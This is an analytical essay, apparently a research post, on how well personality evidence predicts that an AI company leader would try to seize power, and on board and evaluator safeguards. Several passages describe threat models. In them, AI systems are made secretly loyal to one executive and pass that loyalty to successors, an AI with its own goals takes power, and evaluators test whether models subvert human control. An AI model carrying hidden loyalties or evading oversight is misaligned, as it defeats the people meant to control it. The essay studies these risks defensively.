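That 41% depends on how common violence was. About 32% of people in the typical sample were violent, because most were already offenders or psychiatric patients. If a tool with the same error rates were used on the 1,000 leaders, it would flag about 643 of them, 9 of whom would attempt a coup. Its positive predictive value would be 1.4%, barely above the 1% base rate. Counting only high-risk ratings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the 10 who would attempt a coup. The test in the table is rather more accurate than this tool.

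Later research has not found much improvement. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals and judged 49 of them to be at high risk of bias. In pairs of one patient who became violent and one who didn't, the four tools with enough good data gave the violent patient the higher score between 64% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fazel (2026), in *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry*, describes newer models as promising, but says researchers still need to study whether the models improve decisions.

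More data and better algorithms don't remove the base-rate problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. It measured the algorithms by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a flag is among people who later commit the act than among people who don't. The algorithms' ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 3.5 (70% divided by 20%) for the invented test for leaders. Even so, in studies that followed patients over time, only about 6% of the people flagged for suicide died by suicide, and the algorithms missed more than half of the people who did.

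Spittal and colleagues also calculated how an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 would perform in different groups. If 16% of a group harm themselves within a year, 66% of the people the algorithm flags will be among them. If 2% do, that share falls to 17%, and if one in 10,000 do, it falls to 0.1%.

Terrorism is a closer comparison because it is both rare and political. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 people in total. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. Scores on one tool, the TRAP-18, correlated strongly with extremist violence (0.62), but the outcomes were already known when researchers scored the cases. Critics also point out that much of the research on risk factors looks at what attackers have in common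 without checking how many non-attackers share it, a gap also found in biographies of successful usurpers.

### A single act is harder to predict than an average

Traits predict single acts rather weakly, even when the behaviour is common. The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that correlations between personality questionnaires and behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.3. People were also less consistent than most psychologists had assumed, so someone who was honest about money might still cheat in an exam. The book began the person–situation debate, a long argument about whether traits or circumstances matter more.

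Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been trying to predict the wrong thing. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019) summarises his finding that measurements of behaviour become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions. Sleep, mood, who else is in the room and many other things affect what someone does on one day, but their effects tend to cancel out over many occasions.

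Suppose executives' harshness towards subordinates in one meeting correlates at only 0.2 with their harshness in any other meeting. Their average harshness over ten meetings would then correlate at about 0.71 with their average over another ten, so you could learn much more about an executive from ten meetings than from one.

Epstein's reply defends traits well, but it doesn't help much in predicting a single event like a power grab. One could object that a power grab is a series of acts, since the leader has to recruit allies, mislead the board and ignore warnings, perhaps for months. Traits may predict that whole pattern better than one impulsive decision. But the attempt can still depend on a few particular events, such as whether a key engineer refuses to help.

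A simple threshold model shows what a modest correlation means for one person. The model gives each leader a propensity score that combines everything pushing him towards a power grab, and assumes that the 1% with the highest scores attempt one. If scores follow a bell curve, these leaders score more than 2.33 standard deviations above average.

A leader who is 2 standard deviations above average in narcissism is more narcissistic than about 98% of other leaders. If narcissism and propensity correlate at 0.2, leaders at that level have an average propensity of 0.4 (2 times 0.2). Their propensity scores vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and about 2.5% of them score above 2.33.

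| Leader's level of the trait | Risk if the correlation is 0.2 | Risk if the correlation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 3.9% | 11% |

At a correlation of 0.4, which is about as high as such correlations usually get, a very narcissistic leader is eight times as likely as an average one to attempt a power grab, but still has a 95% chance of never attempting one. Most attempts would come from less narcissistic leaders, because there are so many more of them. Leaders at least 2 standard deviations above average in narcissism would account for only about 16% of attempts at a correlation of 0.4, and 7% at 0.2.

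The model's 1% figure is invented. The model assumes that the trait and the propensity both follow bell curves and are as closely related at the extremes as elsewhere. If extreme narcissists were different in kind, and not just in degree, their risk could be much higher. The model also assumes that every leader faces the same threshold, although some have far better opportunities than others.

Finally, the model assumes a perfect measure of the trait. The Narcissism Index correlated with a narcissism questionnaire at only 0.26 in the larger simulation. If the index also correlated with narcissism itself at 0.26, and its errors were unrelated to power grabs, a leader 2 standard deviations above average on the index would have a risk of about 1.7%, even if narcissism correlated with propensity at 0.4.

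### Nobody in the samples could have done it

All of these calculations assume a correlation between the trait and the propensity that no study has measured. None of the chief executives in studies of acquisitions and accounting had AI systems that could help overthrow a government.

The correlation could be higher for a power grab than for acquisitions, because buying a company requires fewer unusual traits than overthrowing a state. It could also be lower, or even negative if narcissists feared losing people's admiration.

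Research on violence shows that predictions can get worse even when a tool is applied to a similar group of people. Ogonah and colleagues warn that a tool's performance depends heavily on the people and the setting. Tools that researchers had tested mostly on men typically did worse in the two studies that included only women, though these had just 71 and 45 participants. If a tool may not work equally well for male and female patients leaving similar hospitals, it is risky to assume that a finding about mergers applies to coups.

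Extrapolation sometimes works better than people expect, though. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and others, which found that psychological and personality factors familiar from research on ordinary violence explained more about extremism than people's social backgrounds did. Many researchers had expected the risk factors for ordinary violence to reveal little about terrorism. Terrorism researchers could check this because they had actual terrorists to study, but no such check is possible yet for AI-assisted power grabs.

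### A poor prediction can still justify a precaution

A 3.4% chance is far too low to justify accusing someone, but it could be more than enough to justify a precaution. People often act on small risks of very bad outcomes, just as an airline would ground a plane with a 3.4% chance of crashing.

Suppose a power grab would do $1 trillion of harm and some precaution would reliably prevent it. The precaution is then worth up to $34 billion (3.4% of $1 trillion) for a leader flagged by the test, and up to about $3.8 billion for a leader cleared by it, whose remaining risk is 3 in 795.

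A $100 million audit would therefore be worthwhile for every leader, whatever the test found. The test would change the decision only for precautions costing between $3.8 billion and $34 billion each. So when the harm is very large and the precaution is cheap, there is a strong case for applying it to all leaders, and personality evidence adds little to that case. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offer effective aftercare, instead of using a prediction to choose who gets help.

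Researchers who study violence prediction formalize this calculation as net benefit, which is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by how much harm each one does. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) used it to evaluate a tool for psychiatric patients.

That weight should be large when the precaution punishes someone. Fazel and colleagues estimate that authorities using the tools they studied would have to detain two people to prevent one from committing violence. A government using the test for leaders would have to remove 29 of them to prevent one attempt. Fazel and colleagues say that long detention is a serious harm, which calls for more accurate predictions, but that the danger to other people may make false alarms more tolerable.

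The argument for precautions also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. If only one leader in 100,000 would attempt a power grab, a flagged leader's risk would be about 0.0035%. Auditing even him would then be worth only $35 million, less than the audit's $100 million cost.

### Several signs can add up

A single sign may be weak, but investigators usually have more than one, and the easiest way to combine them is with odds. If 1% of leaders would attempt a power grab, the starting odds for any one leader are 1 to 99. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, provided that the signs are independent.

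| Number of independent signs, each with a ratio of 3.5 | Chance that the leader would attempt it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 60% |

If the signs were independent, four fairly weak ones would be enough to make an attempt more likely than not. This is a serious reply to the base-rate argument, but independence is a demanding condition. Among leaders who would never attempt a power grab, those who show one sign must be no more likely than the rest to show another. The same must be true among leaders who would attempt one.

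Personality evidence usually won't meet this condition. People high in narcissism tend to be high in psychopathy as well, so an entitled manner and a lack of remorse are partly the same sign. Two colleagues who call a leader dishonest may have heard the same story from a third. Using different sources doesn't help if they all reflect the same thing, such as an abrasive manner that many harmless people share.

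The second sign adds very little when it usually accompanies the first. If, among leaders with the first sign, 60% of the harmless ones and 85% of the would-be usurpers also have the second, instead of the 20% and 70% that independence would require, the two signs together have a ratio of about 5 instead of 12. The leader's risk is then 4.8% instead of 11%.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues cite a study by Jensen and LaFree that found risk factors for extremism to be at least partly cumulative, because additional factors improved the prediction of attacks on people. Some researchers have doubted that these factors are cumulative at all.

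A single sign that was 50 times as common among would-be usurpers as among other leaders would raise the risk from 1% to about 34%, much more than several weak signs would. It is hard to think of a personality trait that strongly linked to usurpation. An action might be, such as a leader secretly ordering engineers to make an AI system obey only him, because few leaders would do that for an innocent reason.

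### Do traits matter more when nobody can say no?

People behave alike when a situation strongly constrains them. Cautious and reckless passengers all sit down when a plane is about to land, but you would learn more about them by watching them drive on an empty road. Psychologists call situations like the landing strong and those like the empty road weak. If traits affect behavior more in weak situations, studies of executives who answer to boards and courts may understate how much traits would affect a leader whom nobody could stop.

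There is some evidence that personality matters more at work when people have more freedom to act. In *Autonomy as a Moderator of the Relationships Between the Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, Barrick and Mount (1993) studied 146 managers and found that conscientiousness and extraversion predicted performance better in those with more freedom to decide how to do their jobs. Knowledgeable outside directors weakened the link between narcissism and risk at American banks, and the deaths of national leaders affected economic growth mainly in autocracies. But *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, a review by Cooper and Withey (2009), found surprisingly little direct support for the general idea.

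Constraints can also make predictions look less accurate than they are. Ogonah and colleagues point out that if a hospital closely supervises a high-risk patient and he harms nobody, researchers can't easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or the supervision worked. Similarly, a narcissistic founder who never abused his power may have been harmless, or a good board may have restrained him.

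Removing constraints would strengthen the effect of traits, but it would also make attempting a power grab easier for everybody. In the threshold model, suppose that powerful AI lowers the threshold so that 10% of leaders would attempt one instead of 1%. A leader 2 standard deviations above average in narcissism would then have a risk of 18% at a correlation of 0.2, or 30% at 0.4. A leader with average narcissism would have a risk of 8% to 10%, which is higher than the very narcissistic leader's risk of 2.5% to 4.8% with the constraints in place.

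## What does this imply for the chance that an AI company leader would try to seize power?

We have no track record for estimating the chance that an AI company leader would try to seize power. But we can break that chance into parts, and personality research is much more relevant to some parts than to others.

### Four conditions for an attempt

A leader will attempt a power grab only if four conditions hold. He must have AI systems that obey him and are powerful enough to overthrow a government. He must be willing to use them that way if he thought it would work, and he must expect it to work. Finally, nobody must stop him before he starts. The chances below are invented, and each is the chance that a condition holds if the earlier ones do.

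| Condition | Invented chance | How personality might matter |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the means | 30% | Ambition may help him build such systems first |
| He is willing | 5% | Entitlement, callousness or a wish to dominate could make him more willing |
| He expects to succeed | 50% | Overconfidence could make a poor chance look good |
| Nobody stops him first | 60% | A manipulative leader may find it easier to deceive his board |

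Multiplying these gives 0.45%, or about one in 220. Research on personality traits mainly helps estimate whether a leader would be willing, and perhaps whether he would overestimate his chances. Tripling either the probability that he is willing or the probability that he gets the means would triple the result.

The conditions also affect each other, because a willing leader may work to get the means and to remove obstacles. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. If a willing leader had a 50% chance of getting the means and an 80% chance of not being stopped, the result would be 1%, more than twice the earlier figure.

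Other leaders might gain the means to seize power without seeking them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that chief executives have ordinary reasons to want AI systems that follow their orders, whether or not they intend to seize power. It also suggests that many people might be opportunists, who would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. Former colleagues of such people would have seen no plotting to report.

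### How AI could replace accomplices

Even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence once it surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, and can control robots that replace soldiers and workers.

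A chief executive might first replace most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next. Eventually an army might buy robots that run on these systems. Or he could keep the strongest systems to himself and use them to hack military robots or to design weapons and build them in secret. He might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

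This argument is about opportunity, so it would apply even if AI leaders had ordinary personalities. But the opportunity may also change which traits matter. A conventional plotter has to recruit people who will risk their lives and trust him with the secret. Managers high in psychopathy were poor team players in Babiak and colleagues' study, and the same weakness may have stopped some callous people from organising coups. It would matter much less to someone who could use AI systems instead of human accomplices.

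### The argument from dark traits

More than two million people have taken an online test of the dark factor, the disposition that the dark traits share. About 3% of them averaged at least 4 out of 5, which means broadly agreeing with statements such as "People who mess with me always regret it". *What is malevolence?* describes such answers as concerning in anyone with significant influence over very powerful AI. If six AI leaders were drawn at random from the test-takers, the chance that at least one scored that high would be about one in six. The test-takers chose to visit the website, though, so they may not be typical.

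According to the essay, leaders are likely to be worse than randomly chosen people, partly because people with dark traits seem to want power more. It cites Houston (2019), who found that all four dark tetrad traits were associated with motivation to gain power, and O'Reilly and Pfeffer (2021), who found that narcissists are more willing to engage in office politics and think they are better at it. Houston's finding is relevant to whether a leader would be willing to seize power. O'Reilly and Pfeffer's may also be relevant to whether he would overestimate his chances, although being good at office politics is very different from being able to take over a country.

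In a 2022 study that the essay describes, candidates for German state parliaments rated themselves 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on the dark factor, on a scale from 1 to 5, than German students did. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI company leaders.

The essay adds that the arrival of very powerful AI could bring the kind of instability that favours ruthless leaders. Selection for dark traits would then strengthen just as the leaders gained the means to seize power. This is plausible, but the essay says its case for expecting malevolent people in power rests mostly on first-principles reasoning.

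*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025) considers people who have already decided to take over. Davidson thinks that someone who seized power for himself and a small group would probably be "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". The essay, which he calls a rough research note, mainly compares rule by such a person with rule by AI. Even if he is right, very few leaders with dark traits may ever try to seize power.

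Dark traits could still make a successful power grab more harmful. Davidson suggests that people with these traits often mistreat others to get ahead, so a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to do so. But in a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that past conquerors sometimes treated people well because they needed their cooperation, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with AI would not need it. Historical evidence can't settle the question, because every ruler so far has needed other people.

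### Reasons to doubt that leaders would be willing

The case for concern depends on AI leaders being more willing than other people to seize power, or at least on such willingness being fairly common, and there is little evidence for either. Common measures of narcissism in chief executives are poor. Venture capital probably favours risk-taking, but nobody has shown that it favours callousness. The disagreeable students whom Anderson and colleagues followed gained no more power than others.

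Even if selection favours a dark trait, it may not make leaders as a group much more willing to seize power. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) that put the prevalence of psychopathy at about 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. These figures depend heavily on which test researchers use. But suppose they are right, and suppose, to use an invented number, that people with psychopathy are six times as likely as others to be willing to seize power. Willing people would then be only about a third more common in these professions than among adults in general, because most of the professionals don't have psychopathy. Even if everyone who was willing had psychopathy, willing people would be less than three times as common.

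AI leaders also have a lot to lose. As a rough illustration, we can treat power as if it were money and again assume logarithmic utility. A leader with $10 billion considers a power grab that would give him control of $10 trillion if it succeeded, and leave him in prison with the equivalent of $1 million if it failed. Trying would raise his expected utility only if his chance of success were above 57%. For someone with $10 million facing the same prize and punishment, the threshold would be 14%.

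Lawful success may also satisfy much of a leader's ambition. The head of a frontier AI company can legally become one of the richest and most influential people in the world. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that, beyond physical needs, most of what people want is for others to feel or behave in certain ways towards them. A leader who wants admiration already gets a good deal of it, and might get less of the sincere kind after a coup.

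Another commenter replied that people seldom decide they have enough, because their standards keep rising. Someone like Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, might see staff to clean his mansion as a basic need. Both commenters could be right, since the leader with $10 billion in the example above always wants more but still refuses to bet what he has on a poor chance.

That restraint depends on his doubting that he would succeed. If AI raised his chance to 90%, an attempt would be worth making by the same calculation. An overconfident leader might also make an attempt that had a 30% chance of success because he believed the chance was 60%. Overconfidence would therefore lead to more attempts, but many of the extra ones would fail.

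A leader has good reasons to doubt his chances. A commenter on the fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* considered a chief executive whose AI subtly manipulates politics for him. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that this would multiply his odds of becoming dictator by no more than ten, and that he would still be unlikely to succeed because his odds were so low to begin with. A 0.1% chance, for example, would rise to at most about 1%.

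A leader who used AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power this way can't easily use people to control the AI at the same time, so an AI with its own goals could take the power for itself. A leader who understood this risk would have another reason not to try, though one who believed that only his company could build trustworthy AI might dismiss the risk.

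### Fear and conviction

People without dark traits can still be willing to seize power. Davidson thinks that willingness depends more on how strongly someone feels bound to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. A generous person who judges actions only by their results might seize power to end poverty, while a selfish person who takes the law seriously would not.

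The fictional scenarios in Forethought's report include several such motives, none of which requires a person to enjoy cruelty or crave admiration. In one, the head of a government AI project fears that defence officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes the systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, he has robots surround the White House. In another, military officers become convinced that the civilian government will fatally weaken national security. In a third, a chief executive acts when the government tries to break up his company.

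A leader who believes that a competitor is about to seize power may also try to seize it first, even if the competitor has no such plan. Fear of what Google might do with AI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, although starting a company is a lawful and much milder response. Careless public claims that one leader wants to be a dictator could therefore make others more willing to seize power themselves.

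Moral conviction doesn't rule out dark traits. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had power. It also describes communal narcissists, who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want to be admired for it. So a leader's sincere wish to save the world is weak evidence that he would respect limits on his power.

If many people would be willing to seize power out of fear or conviction, willingness may be more common than we would estimate from the prevalence of dark traits. But selection for dark traits would then matter less, because it would add relatively few people to those already willing.

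### The chance that at least one of six is willing

A small effect on each leader can become a large effect on a group. Suppose that 5% of people would be willing to seize power, so the odds for any one person are 1 to 19. If the path to leading an AI company favours such people enough to multiply those odds by 4, the odds become 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance that any given leader would be willing.

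Without selection, if there are six leaders and each is willing or unwilling independently of the others, the chance that all six are unwilling is 0.95^6, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one is willing. With selection, that chance is 68%. The table repeats the calculation for lower starting rates, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

| Share of people who would be willing | Each leader's chance after selection | At least one of six, without selection | At least one of six, with selection |
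|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 21% |
| 5% | 17% | 26% | 68% |

Multiplying the odds by 4 is a high estimate of the effect of selection. In the psychopathy example, selection made people willing to seize power only about a third more common, which would raise the 26% to about 34%. A larger effect would require something that selects for willingness more directly. For instance, people who want to control powerful AI might be especially likely to start companies that build it.

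The leaders' willingness to seize power is also unlikely to be independent. They watch the same rivals, and fear of one another could make several of them willing at once. In the extreme case where either all six are willing or none is, the chance that at least one is willing is 17% rather than 68%.

A willing leader also needs the means to seize power. If only one company pulls far enough ahead for its leader to overthrow a government, only that leader's willingness matters. In the bottom row of the table, the chance that this leader is willing is again 17%, or higher if willing people are more likely to get ahead.

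### The starting rate matters more than the traits

In every row of the table, selection at most quadruples the chance that at least one leader is willing. Without selection, changing the starting rate from 0.1% to 5% raises that chance more than fortyfold, from 0.6% to 26%. People who agree about all the trait research could therefore still disagree widely about the danger if they assume different starting rates.

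Nobody knows what share of people would try to seize power if they had a realistic opportunity. The history of coups can't tell us, because past plotters needed human accomplices and most people never had such an opportunity. Surveys can't either, because someone who would seize power has little reason to say so, and many people may not know what they would do. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says it isn't clear how large a problem malevolent people are compared with other issues, and that there has been very little work on the question.

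Members of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, have instead guessed the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. They put it between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not itself take over. This is the chance of success, so the chance that at least one chief executive is willing must be at least as high. If there were six leaders, each with the same independent chance of being willing, the 2% guess would imply that this chance is at least 0.3%, and the 20% guess that it is at least 3.7%. The true figures would have to be higher if some willing leaders never got the means, were stopped or failed.

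The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, describes one way a leader might be stopped. In one of its endings, the government partly nationalises AI development in time, and the chief executive becomes only one of several people on the committee that oversees it. The group doesn't regard this as a happy ending, because a small committee still holds extreme power.

Selection arguments can reasonably affect how worried someone is about AI leaders as a group, but they are of very little use in judging any one leader, because they imply the same chance of being willing to seize power for every leader. Even in the bottom row of the table, where 5% of people would be willing and selection multiplies the odds by 4, any particular leader has an 83% chance of being unwilling.

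## How can character evidence be used if it predicts poorly?

A board that worries about its chief executive's character can refuse to let him lead, watch him more closely, or adopt rules that would restrain any chief executive. The evidence about his character must be much more accurate for some of these responses than for others.

| Use | Accuracy it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
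|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding someone | High, because the decision punishes him for something he hasn't done | A harmless person loses the job, and the company may lose a good leader | A dangerous person takes charge, with a test result that makes him look safe |
| Closer scrutiny | Moderately better than chance | Investigators' time and some loss of privacy | A dangerous person gets only the ordinary checks |
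| Rules for every leader | None | No individual is singled out, but the rules slow down good leaders too | A leader evades the rules or abolishes them |

Power grabs are so rare that most people excluded by a personality test would never have attempted one. Even a correct exclusion helps only if the replacement is safer. The excluded person may also pose the same risk elsewhere, since a dismissed leader can join or found a competitor.

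A weak sign is more useful as a reason to investigate, because an investigation can find better evidence. The invented test flagged 205 leaders, seven of whom would attempt a power grab. If investigators then found secret preparations by five of those seven and wrongly accused two of the other flagged leaders, five of their seven accusations would be correct, even though the test was poor. But they would never look at the would-be usurpers whom the test cleared, so every leader needs some basic checks.

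### Tests that are hard to fake

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" tests of malevolence, which companies and governments could use like security clearances. They suggest measuring the brain or body directly, because people can fake questionnaires and interviews and can charm or bribe former colleagues. A scan might show, for example, that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when he sees people in pain.

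Their best argument is that a test everyone trusted would let opponents of a malevolent leader act together, because each would know that the others had seen the same evidence. Many people suspected early on that Hitler and Stalin were malevolent, but others could dismiss an accusation as slander, and accusers risked reprisals. The test would have to be very good, since a popular leader who failed it would tell his supporters that his enemies had rigged it.

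No such test seems to be close. Effective Thesis' *Reducing Risks from Malevolent Actors*, a guide for students choosing research topics, still listed the use of such tests in appointments as an open question in July 2022. Brain scans have two problems that more money may not solve. The first is that results for the same person can differ quite a lot from day to day. Elliott and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that common measures of brain activity during a task had an average reliability of only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. The second is that people can cheat. Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that a method of detecting lies with a scanner was right every time, but that its accuracy fell to 33% once participants learned to make tiny movements of a finger or toe.

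Researchers would also need malevolent people to calibrate the test on. The easiest to find are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison. Althaus and Baumann warn that this group probably differs from the disciplined, strategic malevolent people they worry about most.

A good test could also be dangerous. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments might falsely label opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists similarly diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. A founder could use the test against a cofounder who questioned him, especially if the founder chose the tester and the passing score.

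Another objection is that the test would unfairly judge people by traits they can't change rather than by what they have done. Someone who feels little when he sees others suffer may still treat them well on principle. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for traits such as intelligence, and that people accept intrusive checks when the stakes are high. For a top-secret clearance, American investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses and neighbours and read his psychiatric records. This is a fair reply for very powerful jobs, but those investigators mostly collect evidence about conduct, which the candidate can dispute more easily than a brain scan.

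American law limits how private employers can screen people. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, they may not require a medical examination before making a job offer. After the offer, they may require one only if everyone entering that kind of job has to take it. For existing employees, the examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* that a clinical personality questionnaire counted as a medical examination, even though the company used it to choose managers. A scan for psychopathy probably would too. Another law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

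These laws matter less for founders, because nobody hires them. A founder would have to take a test only if someone he depended on, such as an investor or a government customer, required it.

### How the United States vets people who handle nuclear weapons

Since the early 1960s, the US armed forces have used the Personnel Reliability Program to vet people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Before certifying someone, an official interviews them and reviews their background investigation, medical records and personnel records. Supervisors and colleagues must then keep reporting anything that might make them unreliable, such as heavy drinking, debts or a sudden change in mood. Commanders can suspend them while looking into the matter.

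Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the programme, reported that in the mid-1970s it covered nearly 120,000 people and disqualified about 5,000 a year, or roughly 4%. Drug abuse was the most common reason. These figures are old, and the nuclear forces are much smaller now, but they show that the programme mostly catches ordinary unreliability rather than a wish to seize power.

Nobody knows how much safer the vetting programme makes the weapons. No American service member is known to have detonated one without authority, but locks and a rule against anyone being alone with a weapon also help prevent that. There is no similar force without vetting for comparison. The programme certainly misses some misconduct. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known that others were cheating.

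It also doesn't cover the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

An AI company that copied the programme could leave the same gap by vetting the engineers who can alter its models but not the chief executive who gives them orders. Vetting could even help him seize power if he decided what "reliable" meant and used that standard to remove engineers who might refuse his orders. The rule against being alone with a weapon may be better to copy. A company could require people from two departments, neither reporting to the other, to approve any change in whose instructions a model follows. That would restrain engineers and, if the board enforced it, the chief executive too.

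### What can a board do with reports of dishonesty?

Directors can act on reports that a chief executive misleads people without a theory of his personality. They can begin by keeping a dated record of what he said, to whom, what turned out to be true and how he explained the difference. One false statement may be a mistake, but ten that all helped him avoid oversight are much less likely to be mistakes. A written record also remains available after directors leave, and asking for his explanation each time gives him a chance to respond, which OpenAI's board didn't give Altman.

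Directors also need to hear from staff without going through the chief executive. American law already requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential complaints about accounting. A board could extend this to safety and the private use of powerful models, and regularly meet alone with the heads of security, safety and legal affairs. If someone claimed that the chief executive had misquoted the legal department, as Murati did about Altman, a director could ask the department. Some complaints will come from people with grudges or rivals for the chief executive's job, so directors should look for supporting documents before believing a complaint.

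References are most useful before someone gains power, such as when a board is choosing a successor or considering giving a founder extra votes. Because a candidate will suggest friends, the board should choose which former colleagues to call. It should ask them about particular incidents and release them from any agreement not to criticise the company.

Finally, a board can settle in advance who may suspend or dismiss the leader, who would replace him, and who would control the company's most powerful systems in the meantime. Legal authority to dismiss a chief executive is not enough, because others can press the board to take him back, as employees did at OpenAI and Trump did at Nvidia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Nvidia's board had reportedly been preparing to remove Huang when he resigned. A board that expects a dispute should therefore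 work out beforehand what staff, large investors and the government are likely to do.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could notice misconduct even if no one had suspected the leader.

Anthropic was the first to do this. In October it gave this access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company computers and office space, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

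METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

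Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

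On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project of only six weeks. A leader who knew when such a project would end could wait until then to act.

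Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

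According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's team also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he agrees that Altman's promise remains unmet.

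The limits on talking to staff matter especially for evidence about a leader, because colleagues are usually the first to notice that he is misleading people. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

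### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that describes four layers of control. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for those layers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
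| An internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim for it to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Two months after the signing, the companies had mostly agreed on deadlines. OpenAI says its agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and it doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

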